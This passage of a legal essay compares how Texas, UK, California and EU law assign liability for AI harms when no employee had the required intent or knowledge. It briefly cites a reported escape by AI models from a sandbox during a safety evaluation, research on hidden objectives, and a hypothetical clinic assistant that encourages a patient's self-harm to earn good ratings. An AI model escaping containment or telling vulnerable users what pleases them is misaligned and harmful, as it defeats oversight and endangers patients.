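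*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a related reward for government agencies, in which courts would defer more readily to an agency that had audited its AI tools against set standards. Each agency would keep a file on how it had evaluated and monitored each system and which versions it had used. The file would also help an expert reconstruct what a model was like on a certain day.

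Rewarding companies in this way is riskier, because protection from a lawsuit can leave an injured person to bear the loss. If a company reports a fault, it would be fairer to protect it from fraud claims and extra penalties based on the report, but still let patients recover ordinary compensation. The protection should end if the company does not act. If it reported in March that its assistant endorsed dangerous doses and was still selling the same version to clinics in September, the report should count as proof that it knew.

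## Laws that require, replace or drop proof of intent

Legislatures can avoid some of these problems by changing what a claimant or prosecutor has to prove. Texas, the United Kingdom, California and the European Union have recently made very different choices, and the differences matter most when nobody at a company knew all the facts.

### Texas: somebody must have meant it

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*) took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its bans depend on intent.

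| What the Act bans | The intention it requires |
|---|---|
| Developing or deploying AI that encourages self-harm, violence or crime | "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" |
| Discrimination against a protected group | "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" |
| Infringing constitutional rights | "with the sole intent" of doing so |
| Making child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes | "with the sole intent" of doing so |
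| Sexual text chats in which the AI poses as a child | "intentionally develop or distribute" |
| Social scoring by government bodies | "with the intent to calculate or assign a social score" |

A few duties don't depend on intent. For example, health-care providers that use AI in treatment must tell their patients, so a clinic could break that rule by forgetting to tell them.

"Sole intent" is an odd standard for a business, because a company that sells a deepfake app also intends to make money. Read literally, the standard would exempt nearly every commercial product, so judges will probably take the phrase to mean the system's purpose. Even on that reading, the standard would not cover a general image generator that people often misuse.

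The bans are hardest to enforce when nobody designed the harmful behaviour. One example is the lending model that rejects far more applicants of one race because it has learned to rely on postcodes. Under the Act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent, so the state would need more evidence, such as an engineer's message welcoming the result. The self-harm ban raises the same difficulty because "intentionally aims" sounds like purpose in the Model Penal Code's sense, and a company can know that its chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm without wanting it to. Judges must read the Act broadly to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks", but a broad reading can hardly extend the ban to companies that only foresee harm.

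Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, so injured people can't sue under it. After a complaint, he can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, test metrics and known limitations. These would mostly show what the company knew. He would need internal messages to find out what it intended, and he can request them as other relevant documentation. The company then has 60 days to fix the violation. If it doesn't, it owes $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one.

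The Act also protects a company that "discovers a violation" through its own testing, which should make companies less tempted to avoid testing. But this protection is poorly suited to bans that depend on intent, because testing can show that a model encourages self-harm but not that the company meant it to. The wording also doesn't require the company to fix what the testers found in order to be protected.

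### The United Kingdom: one guilty senior manager

In September 1969, a pensioner named Coane went to a Tesco supermarket in Northwich to buy washing powder. A poster offered it at 2s. 11d., but he found only packets at the normal price and had to pay 3s. 11d. The cheap packets had run out the evening before, and an assistant had restocked the shelf without telling the manager. The manager had not checked the shelf, although he had written "All special offers O.K." in his record book that morning.

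Magistrates fined Tesco £25 for a misleading price, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction in *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). The offence required no guilty mind, but Tesco had a defence if another person was at fault and Tesco itself had taken all reasonable care. The Lords held that the manager of one of Tesco's several hundred shops counted as another person. Lord Reid explained that only the directors, and people to whom they have fully delegated part of their role, act as the company, and that when such a person acts, "his mind is the mind of the company".

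The prosecution had warned that "the more remote the owner, the less likely is he to be convicted". This was largely right for serious crimes, to which courts applied the same "directing mind" test. The Law Commission's *Corporate criminal liability* acknowledges that small companies can be much easier to hold to account than large ones, where more people share the decisions.

Parliament widened the test in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, but only for economic crimes such as fraud. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which replaced that provision on 29 June 2026, covers every offence. If a senior manager "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority commits an offence", the organisation commits it too. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the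 organisation's activities.

When senior staff commit the offence, the new rule is harsher on the company than respondeat superior. The company has no defence of good compliance and need not have benefited, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains in its briefing *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). Posner's embezzler, if he was senior enough, could therefore make a British company guilty of the fraud he committed against it.

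The rule does not combine what different people know, however, because a senior manager has to commit the offence first. Suppose the head of evaluations knows that a chat assistant is unsafe, while the head of sales honestly tells clinics that it is safe. Both are senior managers, but neither has committed fraud, so there is no offence to attribute to the company. Software can't count as a senior manager, because the Act defines one as "an individual".

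Prosecutors may not need to convict the manager. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2023) thought they could try the company alone under the 2023 version, though they would still have to prove the manager's crime. A briefing by the law firm CMS, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, gives the example of a senior manager who directs or authorises computer hacking. Approving a security test from which AI agents later escape would not normally be enough. According to Osborne Clarke, nobody had brought a prosecution under the 2023 version by July 2026, so the courts have yet to work out the limits.

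Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, argues that the senior-manager rule can label companies unfairly. If a senior manager bribed a customer just after the board had reminded everyone of its zero tolerance for corruption, the company would still be guilty of bribery. Horder prefers offences of failing to prevent a crime, which describe the company's own fault more accurately and let it defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures. Parliament created such an offence for fraud in 2023, but limited it to large organisations. The offence applies whatever the fraudster's rank, but somebody must still have committed a fraud, so it doesn't cover cases where every employee was honest.

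British law already goes further when somebody dies. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a court can convict an organisation if the way it managed its activities caused a death and grossly breached its duty of care. Senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach, but prosecutors no longer need to find one manager who was grossly negligent, the requirement that defeated the ferry prosecution. The Law Commission has endorsed a similar principle for all offences of negligence, under which a court could convict a company of "collective negligence" even if no individual was negligent. Parliament has not adopted this as a general rule, and the Commission did not propose anything comparable for knowledge or intent.

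### California: no blaming the model

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The advice was wrong, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt C$812.02.

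California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman who wrote the bill, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

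California's AB 316 is simple, but probably not very powerful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had won with the defence the bill bans, and noted that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. One of the bill's supporters, a group that campaigns on technology and democracy, told the committee that the bill would not make cases easier to prove.

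Business groups feared that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, but the enacted text expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation and foreseeability. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists evidence of other people's fault as also allowed. A company can therefore argue that no careful developer would have expected the model to do what it did, but not that the company isn't responsible because the model did it. The two arguments may rely on much the same testimony.

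AB 316 has even less effect on claims that require knowledge or intent. When a company accused of fraud replies that none of its staff knew the truth, it is denying something the plaintiff has to prove, not blaming the model.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, does more to address one kind of scattered knowledge. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The largest of these developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. A statement is exempt if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

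The exemption requires a statement to be reasonable as well as honest. Suppose the company whose annual report wrongly stated that its model had "passed all pre-release safety tests" had been referring to tests for catastrophic risk. Its drafters were honest, and investors would have to prove at least recklessness. Under SB 53, the statement could still be a violation if a reasonable company would have checked with its evaluators first. The state would not have to attribute the evaluators' knowledge to the drafters, because failing to ask the evaluators would make the statement unreasonable.

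SB 53 is narrow, though. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An assurance to clinics about medicines would usually fall outside the law's scope. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law's separate duty to report safety incidents within 15 days did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

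### The European Union: a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, does not require proof of a guilty mind. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while products already on sale by then generally stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive expressly treats software as a product, which was previously disputed.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This test does not depend on what anyone at the company knew or wanted.

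Proving a defect in a large AI model could still be beyond most patients, so the directive helps them. Once a claimant has shown her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence "at its disposal", with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that what she alleges is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

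The disclosure duty helps when facts are scattered, because it applies to the company as a whole. The company may have to produce the training team's records, the evaluators' results and the monitoring software's flags. The court can then consider them together as evidence about the product, without deciding whether the company "knew" what they contained.

Knowledge still matters in one defence. A manufacturer can escape liability if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence depends on what could have been discovered, so a company cannot rely on it merely because it never looked. It would also fail if the company's own evaluators had already found the problem.

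No court has decided whether a chatbot's wrong answers can make it a defective product under the new directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise states that information is not a product. An AI company may argue that its assistant's answers are also just information. But an assistant is probably different, because it is software whose function is to produce advice, whereas a newspaper only carries advice somebody else wrote.

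The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data. Clinics could not use it to recover lost business, and it does not punish anyone.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue for moving away from intent more generally. They say current AI programs don't have intentions as people do. Like Diamantis, they worry that companies could escape liability by using software instead of employees, and they argue that this substitution should not reduce the care a company owes the public.

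Ayres and Balkin would judge the people and companies behind a program by objective standards. Courts already do this when they ask whether a driver was careful, or presume that someone intended the foreseeable results of an act. In a defamation case over a chatbot's output, for example, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions against false accusations, since it makes little sense to ask whether the chatbot knew it was lying.

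This proposal doesn't depend on whether models have aims. Experiments on models with hidden objectives may eventually show that "without intentions" is inaccurate, but a court could still judge the developer's precautions the same way.

Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, finds that courts have mostly managed with existing law because they look at what companies did rather than whether the AI itself did wrong. In a Georgia case about a false accusation generated by ChatGPT, for example, the court ruled for OpenAI. Courts in such cases have considered a company's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors, and have refused to hold it liable merely for releasing a system that could be wrong. Petrin thinks real gaps are rare and sees two: harm that nobody could have foreseen even with reasonable care, and offences that require an intent or knowledge that no person had.

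The gap doesn't justify dropping the intent requirement everywhere. A fraud conviction would mislabel a company whose staff had all been honest, which is Horder's concern. Judges can also use intent to grade penalties. A company that builds a chatbot to push people towards self-harm deserves a far harsher penalty than one whose chatbot does so because of a badly chosen reward, even if the injuries are identical.

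In the Tesco case, Lord Reid said that many consumer laws become impossible to enforce if prosecutors have to prove a guilty mind, but that if they don't, courts convict people who are "entirely blameless". He would have preferred judges to presume fault and let defendants prove that they were not to blame. That approach would work well for regulatory offences by AI companies, because the companies hold nearly all the evidence. It is harder to justify for fraud or violent crime, where a company might be unable to prove its innocence merely because it had kept poor records.

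Another compromise is to keep the requirement of intent but infer intent from how a company runs its systems, as Justice Gordon did with the Australian college. Horder objects that a system or culture is a continuing state of affairs, while a crime such as fraud is an act at a particular moment. The objection has some force, but less where the company changed its system on a known date, as the college did when it removed its safeguards.

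The case for dropping intent is strongest for compensation. An injured patient needs the same treatment whether the company was malicious or careless, and the company is better able than she is to prevent or insure against such injuries. But that doesn't justify making AI companies pay for every harm regardless of fault. Petrin points out that the risks of AI vary widely with its use, and prefers to limit strict liability to specific applications. The EU's rules are a middle course, because the claimant still has to show that the product was less safe than people could expect.

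### One answer under each law

Suppose the company that sells its chat assistant to clinics releases a new version in January 2027. A depressed patient tells the assistant that she deserves to be hurt. It agrees, and she injures herself badly. As before, the relevant facts were split among the training, evaluation and release teams, though this time the evaluators had seen the assistant agree with harmful beliefs.

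| Law or proposal | What somebody would have to prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Act | The company built or deployed the assistant in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm | The state loses, because the company was aiming for good ratings |
| UK senior-manager rule | One senior manager committed an offence | No conviction |
| California negligence claim, with AB 316 | The company was careless, and this caused the injury | The patient has a good chance. The company can't blame the model, but can argue that the injury was unforeseeable |
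| California's SB 53 | The company made a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework | Does not apply |
| EU directive | The assistant was defective and caused the injury | The patient has a good chance, if the court does not treat the answer as mere information |
| Ayres and Balkin's standard | The company failed to take reasonable precautions | The patient has a good chance, since one meeting would have revealed the danger |

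Some of the results would change if a senior product manager had read the evaluators' findings, realised that some patients would be hurt and, to win the contract, told the clinics that the assistant was safe. In Britain, the manager may well have committed fraud, and if so the company would be guilty too. In California, the patient could also seek punitive damages, which generally require that an officer, director or managing agent consciously disregarded people's safety or did something equally blameworthy. The Texas case would still be difficult, because the manager wanted to win the contract, not to hurt patients. Under the EU directive, the patient would have to prove the same things as before.
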